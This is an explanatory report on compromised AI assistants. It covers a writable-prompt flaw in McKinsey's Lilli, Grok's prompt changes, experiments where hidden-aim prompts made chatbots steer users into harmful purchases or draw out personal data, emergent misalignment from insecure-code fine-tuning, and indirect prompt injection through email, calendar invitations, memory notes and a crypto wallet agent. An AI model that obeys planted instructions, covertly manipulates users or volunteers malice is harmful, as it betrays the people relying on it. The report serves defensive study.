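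McKinsey replied in a *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026). The firm said it had confirmed the vulnerability promptly and fixed it "within hours". An investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. According to ig.technology, McKinsey also said that the underlying files were stored separately and were never at risk.

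CodeWall's timeline is compatible with this. It emailed McKinsey on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the unprotected parts of the system the next day. But the flaw may have been open almost since Lilli's launch. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's tools and outside testers had failed to find it for more than two years. Neither company has published evidence of when it first appeared.

CodeWall's account warrants caution, partly because the company has a commercial interest in making the intrusion sound serious and ends its post by inviting organisations to try its product. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform (2026)*, a sceptical review, finds the flaw credible but notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of how much it had accessed. The figures could be records the agent retrieved, or just totals it saw in the database. The review also finds too little technical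 detail to support the claim of full read and write access within two hours.

Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended the post before publication. That review makes gross errors in the post less likely, but it does not mean that McKinsey endorsed the figures. The two companies may also be answering different questions, since CodeWall emphasises what an intruder could have reached, while McKinsey reports what its investigators found intruders had accessed.

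McKinsey's statement covers client data but not the prompts. There is no sign that anyone changed the prompts, and CodeWall says it tested only as much as it needed to verify the flaws. Harm to Lilli's users is therefore only a possibility, and the evidence that an intruder could have changed the prompts comes mainly from CodeWall. A statement that McKinsey had compared the live prompts with trusted copies would have been more reassuring about the prompts than its finding about client data.

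### Whether anyone would notice a subtle change

Users quickly noticed the May change to Grok because it produced obviously irrelevant answers, such as replies about South Africa to questions about baseball. Grok was also answering in public, so people could compare its replies and find the pattern. The February change was narrower, affecting only certain questions about misinformation, and users found it with the help of the reasoning display.

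CodeWall describes how an intruder might have used Lilli's prompts more quietly, for example to slightly alter its financial models or risk assessments. Consultants would have been inclined to trust the results because they came from the firm's own tool. Consultants also ask different questions in private conversations, so they would have had few chances to spot a pattern like the one on X. An intruder could also have told Lilli to include confidential information in its answers, and a consultant might then have copied that information into a document for another client.

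A later change to Grok suggests this concern is realistic. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked several chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific argument for ethnic nationalism on a scale from 0 to 100. In late October and early November 2025, Grok 4's web version gave scores from 10 to 92, with an average of 33. From 8 to 11 November, its scores were all between 70 and 75. The same model averaged about 25 in both periods when the researchers used it through the API, the connection that programmers use.

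The most likely explanation is a change to the web version. On 7 November, Musk had reposted a message citing sources inside xAI about an update to Grok's system prompts. Scarso and colleagues found no official documentation of the change and could not confirm its cause. These rounds of their study were also exploratory, with fewer tests than the later ones.

Grok continued to answer the researchers' control questions correctly, accepting basic evolutionary theory and rejecting a discredited account of inheritance. Someone who checked only its general knowledge of biology would have missed the shift. The researchers found it because they had asked the same question repeatedly before and after it. Nothing suggests this change was unauthorised, but an intruder's edit could have had a similar effect.

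CodeWall's claim that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail" is too strong. The sceptical review points out that this depends on whether the organisation records database changes and keeps earlier versions of its prompts, and well-run organisations may do both. An administrator who looked might therefore easily find an edit that users could not detect from the answers.

### Old flaws and new consequences

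The review calls the Lilli case "a conventional application security failure" on a system that happens to run AI. Nobody tricked the language model, and the same missing login checks would have exposed an ordinary customer database. This was an ordinary software flaw under the test in the DSIT assessment, which is whether the flaw would exist without the AI. McKinsey fixed it by securing the web service around the model, which also supports that view.

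Others accept this but consider the consequence new. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, told The Stack that the flaws were "Classic AppSec failures", meaning familiar mistakes in application security. He was more concerned about the writable prompts, which could have let an intruder silently change how Lilli responded to every employee. Traefik's *The McKinsey Breach Was SQL Injection* (2026) makes much the same argument, though Traefik sells software and has a commercial interest in the subject.

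Protecting data against unauthorised changes is one of the oldest aims of computer security, so Rai overstates the case in claiming that traditional security frameworks have no category for this risk. An intruder who could write to a hospital's database could always have changed a patient's prescription, and a doctor might well have trusted it.

Staff can correct a false prescription in one patient's record by checking the original, but a changed prompt can distort the answers to future questions even when all the stored facts are intact. Even after finding the change and restoring the prompt, McKinsey would have had to work out which past answers the change had affected and which client reports had relied on them.

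The review recommends mostly familiar defences: version histories, monitoring and checks that a prompt has not changed without approval. A prompt is much easier to check than millions of customer records because an administrator can compare a single text with a saved copy. Keeping prompts separate from the data that users can search would also have limited the damage from a flaw like Lilli's.

These measures would not be enough against an insider who can approve their own changes or bypass the approval process. According to xAI, someone bypassed its process in May 2025, so the company needed a stricter control over its own staff. For example, it could have set up its systems to reject any new prompt until a second person had approved it. Software teams commonly use such rules for code, but xAI has not shown publicly whether it adopted one for Grok.

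## Experiments on altered assistants and the people who use them

The Grok and Lilli cases do not show how a quiet change to an assistant would affect the people who rely on it. Researchers have partly addressed this question by altering assistants and observing the people who used them, or by altering a model's weights and recording how its answers changed. Any harm in these studies was demonstrated experimentally rather than suffered in a real attack.

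### Assistants with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that most resembles a hostile change of system prompt. Each of its 233 participants got three scenarios, which were either decisions about money, such as choosing a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might be a product that probably did not exist, or a cheap one that tied the buyer to a subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated them again.

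The assistant was always OpenAI's GPT-4o, with one of three prompts. The neutral version had instructions to help the user without bias. The second had a hidden aim of steering the user towards a particular harmful option, and a points system that rewarded success. The third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature. All three received the participant's scores on a personality test.

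In the money scenarios, people who had used the assistant with a simple hidden aim switched to a harmful option 61.4% of the time, compared with 28.3% for those who had used the neutral assistant. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42.3% and 12.8%. The article's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% for the money scenarios, but 61.4% and 28.3% are probably right because they match the effect size that Sabour and colleagues report. The altered assistants also harmed users by failing to help them. About 32% of the neutral assistant's users moved to the best purchase after the conversation, compared with about 5% of those who had used the altered versions.

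The manipulation tactics added almost nothing to the rate of harmful choices, so an intruder who could edit a prompt would only need to give the model a hidden aim and would not need to know any psychology. The tactics may even have made the assistant easier to catch. In the money scenarios, 28.9% of people who faced the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in their comments, compared with 13.2% of those who faced only the hidden aim. Nobody had asked them about motives, so more may have been suspicious. Still, most participants in both groups called the assistant helpful.

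The study is small, with around 40 people in each of its six groups, and it tested only one, older model. Participants judged someone else's imaginary problem and unbranded products that they could not look up, and they lost nothing by choosing badly. Users of the neutral assistant also often switched to a harmful option, so the hidden aim accounts for only a little over half of the harmful switches in the money scenarios.

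In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a Kindle catalogue. They could then keep the book or exchange it for a dollar. Some people used a search page and others talked to one of five recent models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Because these books were selected at random, they were no better or worse on average than the rest, so any preference for them came from the way the system presented them.

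| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

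The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference alone. The large effect appeared when the model was instructed to persuade, and it was similar across all five models. A single edit to a shopping assistant's prompt, or recommendations that an outsider plants in the pages it reads, could plausibly have a comparable effect.

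The readers lost little. Those who had used a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as the others. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. Most of those who had kept their book were evidently content with it, or didn't think a dollar was worth the trouble of changing their minds. The result shows that a model can redirect a cheap purchase between roughly equal goods. It is weaker evidence that a model could talk someone into a bad, expensive purchase.

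Other work suggests that a hostile instruction may work well on one kind of decision and poorly on another, even with the same model. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compared a control condition with models that researchers had steered to manipulate people, and recorded what participants did with small sums of money. In the finance test, which measured whether people invested a bonus, the effect was clear, at 1.52 (95% interval 1.28 to 1.81) on a scale where 1 means no difference. The estimates for public policy and health were 1.25 and 1.16, and neither was statistically significant.

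An altered assistant can also harm users' privacy by asking them for personal information. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan and Such (2025) wrote system prompts to make chatbots draw personal details out of people. In a randomised trial with 502 participants, these chatbots collected significantly more personal information than benign ones. The most effective prompts relied on the social side of privacy, and people who talked to those chatbots saw relatively little risk. An intruder who could change an assistant's prompt and read users' replies, but had no access to the user database, might therefore get much of the same information by having the assistant ask for it.

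### Writing assistants that favour one opinion

Sabour's participants had asked for advice, but people who use a writing assistant usually want help with wording and may not expect it to influence what they think. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first large test of this influence. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggested text from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. The writers could not see this instruction.

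People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally strong effect in the other direction. Using the favourable assistant also shifted people's own opinions. In a survey after the task, 45% of its users said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

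No group used a neutral assistant, which weakens the comparison because having any assistant might change how people write. But this can't explain why the two assistants moved opinion in opposite directions. Laziness doesn't fully explain the effect on the posts, since participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves. Even those who spent four to six minutes on the post wrote differently depending on which assistant they had.

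Few people noticed the slant. Of those who already agreed with the assistant, 10% found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. An intruder who wanted to harden existing opinions would therefore run less risk of discovery than one who wanted to reverse them.

Jakesch and colleagues first produced the slant with a hidden instruction, but when a writer argued firmly for the other side, the model followed the writer. They fixed this by adding a second instruction near the end of the text. They also tried fine-tuning, but it did not reliably produce the opinion they wanted. These were the limits of a 2022 model, and current models follow instructions much better.

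Members of the same team published a follow-up in *Science Advances* in March 2026, with more than 2,500 participants across two experiments. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. On a five-point scale, people who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than people who did not. About three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

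People who accepted none of the suggested text also shifted. If this finding holds, reading the suggestions is enough to have an effect, and an intruder could influence users who believe they are ignoring the tool. But the finding is less secure than the overall one, because these people chose to reject every suggestion and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### How persuasive current systems are

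*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a recent model openly tries to change someone's mind, which these writing assistants never did. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, talked to a human or an AI system without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

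In the first experiment, the AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points more than the neutral chat did. Members of the public raised it by 4.7 points, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. Professional canvassers did no better in a later experiment. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

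The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted how much participants' views shifted, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Whether participants felt that their partner had lied had almost no relation to how much of what they heard was inaccurate.

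This helps an intruder who has taken over an assistant, because they do not need good or true arguments. The assistant already writes long, factual-sounding replies quickly, so users would see nothing unusual in its style. Limiting the length of replies would reduce the effect, but it would also make the assistant less useful to people who want a full answer.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and human canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. The experiment shows that the effect can extend from stated opinions to payments, although the sums were small and a donation to a real charity is not a harm.

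Most of the AI's effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the conversations had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A brief takeover might therefore change few beliefs for long. But users who sent money or signed a contract before the belief faded would still bear the loss.

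### Whether a warning protects people

The evidence on warnings conflicts. In the study of e-book buyers, the warning and the "Sponsored" labels reduced the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In the 2026 study of writing assistants, the researchers told some people beforehand that the AI would be biased and others afterwards that it had been. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, the Cornell professor who worked on both studies of writing assistants, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Science News reports that the team also tried a disclaimer like the one under ChatGPT's text box, which says that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

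Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, got a better result. In their study, which has not yet been peer reviewed, 3,208 Americans talked about politics with a model set up to change their minds. Some first read a short notice explaining that models can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. The notice cut the change in attitudes by 48% (95% interval: 37% to 60%) and did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally.

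The effect was modest, so even half of it is a small change. People who saw no notice moved by about eight points on a 100-point scale, and the pooled benefit of the notice was about two points. The result of the second experiment was also close to the threshold for statistical significance.

The type of influence may explain why this warning worked and the others did not. Someone who has just read about persuasion can recognise an argument and resist it. A suggested half-sentence contains no explicit argument, and a book recommendation looks like the service the user asked for. The wording may also matter, since a warning about mistakes doesn't suggest that anyone is trying to influence the user. But Naaman's team warned people about bias and that didn't work either, so wording is probably not the full explanation.

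Telling participants exactly which way the model would argue gave no significant extra protection over the general notice. This is promising for providers, who can't warn users about a takeover they haven't discovered but could display a general notice all the time. If the notice were part of the app, an intruder who controlled only the system prompt could not remove it. However, Orchinik and Rand showed the notice only once, just before a single conversation, and people who see it every day may stop reading it.

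### Emergent misalignment

These assistants all did what their prompts told them, but changing a model's weights can also have effects that nobody asked for. In February 2025, researchers reported that training a model to do one bad thing had made it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They called this "emergent misalignment", where a misaligned model is one that acts against the intentions of its developers and users. The work appeared in *Nature* in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026).

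Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers also asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers recommended violence or illegal acts, praised Nazi ideology, or asserted that AI should enslave humans. Across eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. When the newer GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned in the same way, the rate was about 50%.

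Betley and colleagues trained comparison models to test simpler explanations. To check whether fine-tuning of any kind would damage the model, they trained one on the same sort of tasks with secure code, and it did not become misaligned. To check whether the training had removed the model's safety limits in general, as a jailbreak does, they fine-tuned another to comply with harmful requests. It complied but did not volunteer similar malice in ordinary conversation. The model trained on unrequested insecure code sometimes did volunteer malice, but it usually still refused openly harmful requests.

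A third comparison tested whether the insecure code alone caused the broad misbehaviour. The code was identical, but the user had asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a class about security. That model did not develop the broad misbehaviour either, so the difference lay in what the code implied about the assistant. In the original examples, the assistant was quietly harming someone who trusted it, and the researchers hypothesise that the model learned this intent and carried it over to other subjects.

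The effect does not require programming data. The team produced a weaker version using lists of numbers written by a model that had been instructed to be evil. Numbers such as 666 were common in these lists. The team also cites other researchers who used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, and found misaligned answers in up to 40% of cases.

Someone who alters a model's weights for one purpose may cause harms they never intended. If an intruder retrained a coding assistant to weaken its users' software, users who asked about their health or marriages could also receive dangerous advice, even if the intruder had no interest in those subjects. The same could happen if a rogue employee with a narrow grievance altered the model. A provider investigating such a case could not assume that the damage was confined to the subject the attacker cared about,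 and would have to consider warning users who had never asked for code.

The side effects could also reveal the takeover. An assistant that praises Nazis in reply to a harmless question will attract attention, as Grok did. But the misbehaviour is easy to miss in testing because it is uneven. The answers got worse when a question resembled the training material in format, and in one experiment the model misbehaved only if the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. A provider that tested only whether the model refused harmful requests could approve a badly misaligned model.

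The team warns that its tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. The training examples were synthetic, and another AI model, GPT-4o, graded the answers. Someone who asks an assistant how to deal with boredom and receives a violent suggestion may also ignore it.

The effect also does not appear in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and found consistent misalignment in only two, both very large. In most cases, stopping the training early avoided the problem while the model kept over 90% of its skill at the new task. Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping works reliably, because in their tests the model kept improving at the task as the misalignment grew. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) give this doubt some support in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They tried different training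 schedules for one narrow task and found no model that behaved clearly better and had learned the task equally well.

If early stopping works, it could help intruders as well as companies that fine-tune models honestly, because a patient intruder could use it to keep a sabotaged model free of conspicuous side effects. If it does not work, this kind of sabotage will tend to have more obvious side effects, and providers will have a better chance of noticing it.

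### How easily retraining reverses it

Early attempts to repair misaligned models were encouraging. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. This realigned the model and reduced the activity of the internal features that contributed most to its misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues write that the repair needed fewer examples than the training that caused the misalignment, and that even harmless examples from an unrelated field helped.

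*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this more widely by misaligning a model from Alibaba's Qwen family in 12 ways and then retraining each version on 12 kinds of good data. It also ran the same kind of test on two other small open models. Misalignment was low after most of the combinations, whether or not the good data was related to the bad. A provider might therefore be able to repair a model without knowing how someone had corrupted it.

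Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how real the recovery is. They put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair and reproduced the original effect, but the rapid repair largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. A possible reason is that a model retrained on short answers learns to be brief, and a brief answer has less room for objectionable content. Such a model would score well on a test but might still misbehave when a user asked for a longer reply.

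Quick retraining is therefore a less certain fix than it looked in 2025. Providers may seldom need it, because if they discover tampering they can usually go back to a saved copy of the original weights, much as an administrator can restore an old prompt. Retraining becomes important if no trustworthy copy exists or nobody knows when the tampering began.

### From paid sessions to real takeovers

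Jakesch's participants spent about six minutes on the whole task, and Hackenburg's conversations took a median of 14 minutes. In real incidents, users have been exposed for hours to weeks, and someone who uses an assistant for work may consult it many times a day. Repeated use could strengthen the effect that faded after Hackenburg's single conversations, but it would also give users more chances to notice a pattern or compare the advice with what happened. None of these studies followed people through weeks of ordinary use, so it is unknown whether they overestimate or underestimate the effect.

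Experiments on paid participants with nothing at stake probably overstate the risk of large losses. People spending a month's salary have reason to read reviews, ask a friend or wait a day, and the laboratory tasks left little room to do so. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that people who volunteer for such conversations may respond differently from those who would avoid them.

The experiments probably underestimate the harm in other ways too. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with reported physical or mental health conditions, for good ethical reasons, but people in distress are among those who turn to chatbots for emotional support. Participants also used an assistant that was new to them, and people may trust a familiar assistant more because it has been right many times. In Sabour's financial scenarios, participants who trusted AI more tended to make worse choices, though the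 link was not statistically significant.

Researchers also had advantages that intruders may lack. They controlled the whole system, chose the topic and, in Sabour's study, gave the model a personality profile of each user. An intruder who could edit only a prompt would have to write one instruction for thousands of different conversations, most of them unrelated to the intended fraud. But an intruder doesn't need an ethics committee's approval and can keep trying new wording until something works.

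Unlike researchers, an intruder usually has to avoid being caught, and the e-book experiment suggests that hiding the steering makes it less effective. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent, fewer people noticed the steering, but the share who chose a sponsored book also fell, from 61.2% to 40.7%. That was still well above the 26.8% who did so when the chatbot only listed those books first. An intruder who wanted to stay in control for weeks might accept the weaker effect, since the steering would reach many more people before anyone complained.

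## Personal assistants redirected by what they read

The assistants in those experiments had a new prompt or new weights. An outsider who can change neither may still be able to redirect an assistant by sending its user something the assistant will read. Google (2025) lists emails, documents and calendar invitations among the places where an attacker can hide instructions.

### How outside text gains influence

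*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces what happens when a user asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The runtime, a program around the model, assembles a system prompt from the agent's standing instructions, stored memories and tool descriptions, then adds the user's request. The model processes this text and outputs either an answer or a request to use a tool, in this case a weather service. The runtime runs the tool, adds the result to the text and gives all of it back to the model, which chooses the next step.

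If the weather page also contains a sentence addressed to AI systems, that sentence goes into the same list as the user's request. David C warned that labelling it as outside material makes the model less likely to obey it but doesn't rule that out. Putting warnings about injection in an agent's standing instructions has the same limitation. Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model applies this guidance, so text that arrives later can override it.

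Telling the model to ignore every instruction in outside text would not work well. If a school emails a parent asking for a form by Friday, the parent may want the assistant to fill it in. A malicious request can look just as ordinary. The difference is whether the user would want the request carried out, and the model often has to guess.

When the model mistakes an attacker's text for a legitimate instruction, the agent is hijacked, as Li defines the term, and the runtime carries out the attacker's request through the user's email, calendar or home controls.

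### The Gemini experiments

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested such attacks on Google's Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. The attacker sent the victim an email or a calendar invitation containing planted text, which had no effect until the victim asked Gemini about recent emails or coming meetings. In many of the tests, the harmful action came only after the victim sent one more ordinary message.

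Google had already tried to contain this kind of problem by giving Gemini separate agents for the calendar, home devices and other services. Only a central model can start these agents, and each agent keeps its working text private. But the calendar agent has to report what it finds to the central model, and in the tests its reports included the planted text. The central model could then start the home agent, so an attacker could use an invitation to control a boiler.

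The researchers got Gemini to turn on an apartment's boiler and lights and open its internet-connected windows. On Android phones, they made it start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, download a file, and open a web page that revealed the phone's rough location. Gemini also sent them the titles of six meetings and the subject line of an email. In other tests, Gemini deleted a calendar event and promoted a crowdfunding project, and Google Assistant read out a false medical diagnosis followed by violent abuse.

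The study covers 14 threats and demonstrates 11 of them in new experiments. Nassi and colleagues infer from their spam test that phishing would work, and from the email leak that a self-spreading worm is feasible. For disinformation, they rely on another researcher's earlier demonstration.

Users can keep strangers' invitations off their calendars by accepting only those from known senders, but Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default setting. The stricter setting also gives no protection against a spouse, boss or former friend, whom they consider plausible attackers. These people may have more reason than a stranger to find out where someone is or watch them at home.

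### How serious the Gemini threats were

Nassi and colleagues adapted an existing method for assessing cyber threats to cars. They gave each threat an impact level, from negligible to critical, based on the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. They calculated likelihood by averaging six scores from 0 to 3. Five were for the attacker's equipment, expertise, knowledge, preparation time and window of opportunity, and the sixth was for how much the user had to do. They then used a matrix to combine impact and likelihood into a risk rating.

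| Threat | Evidence in the study | Original rating | Rating with assumed defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming video of the user | Experiment | Critical | Medium |
| Opening windows | Experiment | Critical | Medium |
| Leaking emails | Experiment | Critical | Medium |
| Self-spreading worm | Argument | Critical | Medium |
| Leaking meetings | Experiment | Very high | Medium |
| Phishing | Argument | Very high | Medium |
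| Abusive output | Experiment | High | Low |
| Turning on the boiler | Experiment | High | Low |
| Switching lights | Experiment | High | Low |
| Locating the user | Experiment | High | Low |
| Spam | Experiment | Medium | Very low |
| Deleting or adding events | Experiment | Medium | Very low |
| Downloading a file | Experiment | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Earlier work | Low | Very low |

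Ten of the 14 threats (71%) were originally rated high or above. Nassi and colleagues report 73%, which matches 11 out of 15, so they may have counted the video attack twice, since they carried it out through both an invitation and an email.

The study rated every threat except phishing "very likely". The attacker needed a laptop, a computing graduate's skills, the victim's email address and less than a day to prepare. By the study's definitions, these requirements score an average of 2.5, just above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely". Even if each threat were one step less likely, the same ten would still be rated at least high.

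However, none of the six scores measures how often Gemini followed the planted text, or how many people would want to attack a given user. "Very likely" therefore means that an attack was easy to mount, not that a typical Gemini user should have expected one.

Some of the impact levels are also debatable. The windows were rated critical because somebody could photograph the user through them, but that would require someone outside at the right moment. Purely psychological harm cannot be rated above moderate on this scale, although violent abuse from a trusted assistant could be dangerous for someone already in distress. Disinformation has the lowest rating, but Nassi and colleagues describe its impact as minor, which should make it a medium risk under their matrix. Even medium may be too low, given how often a hidden aim led people to harmful purchases in Sabour's experiment.

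### What changed after Google's fixes

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. In a June statement, Google said it had extended user confirmation to risky actions, improved its detection of suspicious links, and deployed a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. It also reported that these new defences held when it reran the original attacks with many variations, but it published no success rates.

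The lower ratings in the table are the researchers' estimate for an assistant with five defences they chose, which only partly match Google's. They do not come from retesting Gemini. The researchers assumed that an attacker facing these defences would need AI expertise, a cluster of powerful processors, inside knowledge of the defences and several months of preparation. On that assumption, they judged every threat "unlikely" and rated none higher than medium.

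These estimates are much more fragile than the original ones. The new likelihood scores average about 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". If a skilled attacker could prepare in a few weeks instead of several months, the average would rise to 1.33, and all six medium risks would return to high. Google's fixes may well have made Gemini much safer, but the study's second set of ratings is weak evidence that they did.

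### Recommendations planted in memory

An injected instruction usually loses its effect when the conversation ends, unless the assistant has saved it among its notes about the user. In the agents that Pirch and colleagues describe, the runtime puts relevant memories into the system prompt. An instruction from a web page can therefore end up in the text that models are trained to give the highest priority.

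Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to use AI assistants' memory for marketing. Their web pages had buttons offering to summarise an article with AI. Clicking one opened the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in, to summarise the article but also to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind. They came from 31 real companies, one of them a security vendor, in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. The most aggressive prompts were written to store complete marketing copy. Free tools generate such buttons, so a company can add them to its website without much technical skill.

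If the assistant saves the note, it may treat the note as the user's own preference. Closing the conversation doesn't remove it, and a user who comes back weeks later may never connect a recommendation with a button they clicked on somebody's blog. The user remains exposed until they find and delete the note or the provider removes it. The takeover is narrow because the company influences only certain recommendations, but it could affect the user for months.

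Microsoft also warns that an assistant that has stored the company's site as authoritative might give extra weight to comments other people post there. Many of the sites had comment sections or forums, where another attacker could post a malicious comment and benefit from the company's marketing.

The 50 prompts are real attempts, but Microsoft did not report how many people clicked the buttons, how many assistants saved the notes, or whether anyone made a worse choice because of a saved note. Its examples of a bankrupt business and a child playing an unsafe game are hypothetical. Success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The evidence therefore shows only that users could be harmed.

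Salvi's e-book experiment suggests that many notes would have a limited effect. The large increase in sponsored choices there came from instructions to persuade, which are much stronger than a note that a website is trustworthy. The notes containing sales copy are closer to what Salvi tested. On the other hand, Microsoft looked only at links in email, so it would have missed buttons on pages that nobody had emailed.

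### Harm to real users in 2026

Attackers are trying injection outside the laboratory. In April 2026, Google published a scan of Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Google searched for typical injection phrases, used Gemini to sort the results and had people check them. Most of the injections it found were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or efforts to guide or deter AI readers. A few aimed to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and Google thought the file-deletion attempts were unlikely to succeed.

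Google reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026 but did not give the underlying numbers, so the increase could be from a very small base. The archive it searched leaves out most social media, where others have found injections.

Palo Alto Networks, a security company, took a more alarming view in March 2026. It wrote that attackers were actively using injection as a weapon, and it found web pages that tried to trigger payments, leak data or destroy files. One page advertised supposed military glasses and contained hidden text meant to make an AI system approve the advertisement, though the company knew of no confirmed success against an advertising checker in actual use. It ranked attacks by what the attacker intended because it had little information on which had worked, so its evidence is stronger on attackers' aims than on harm to users.

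Criminals may soon get better at this. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that they are developing tools to attack AI agents this way.

The clearest financial loss came in May 2026, from a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok. An attacker posted a disguised message on X, and Grok decoded it. Bankrbot, an AI agent that could move funds from the wallet, treated Grok's output as a valid command and transferred 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the transfer at $150,000 to $200,000.

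The attacker sold them immediately, which briefly destabilised the price for other holders. According to Giskard (2026), a company that sells AI testing, about 80% of the funds were returned after the DRB community identified the attacker. At the OECD's valuation, that leaves a loss of roughly $30,000 to $40,000. The recovery depended on identifying the attacker, so other victims could not count on getting their funds back.

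This may not be an isolated case. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists*, a post by the developers of a tool that checks prompts for weaknesses, counts at least six incidents in 18 months in which attackers drained such agents. The developers have a commercial or professional interest in the subject and note that no public tracker of such incidents exists. The Cline attack also began with injected text, but it reached users' computers through software they had installed.

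Very little harm to ordinary users of personal assistants has been documented. The public evidence consists mainly of attempted attacks, laboratory demonstrations and a few thefts from cryptocurrency agents. It includes no confirmed case of a private person suffering a loss because an email, invitation or web page redirected their assistant.

The true amount of harm could be larger, because victims may not realise what happened. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a September 2026 demonstration by the security firm Check Point, in which planted instructions made ChatGPT send a test victim's Gmail data to another account while answering the victim's question as usual. In a real attack, Gmail would have recorded the access as coming from an app the victim had connected. OpenAI has blocked this method.

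Demonstrations have continued on other products. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Their targets included Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome.

### Defences and their cost

Gavish (2026), *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes Google's current defences for Gmail, Docs and its other office products. The company looks for new attacks, generates variations on them and uses these to train both its filters and Gemini. The training is meant to make Gemini follow the user and ignore commands in outside text. Gavish reports that attacks now succeed less often because of this training and that Gemini is no less efficient at routine work, but gives no figures for either claim.

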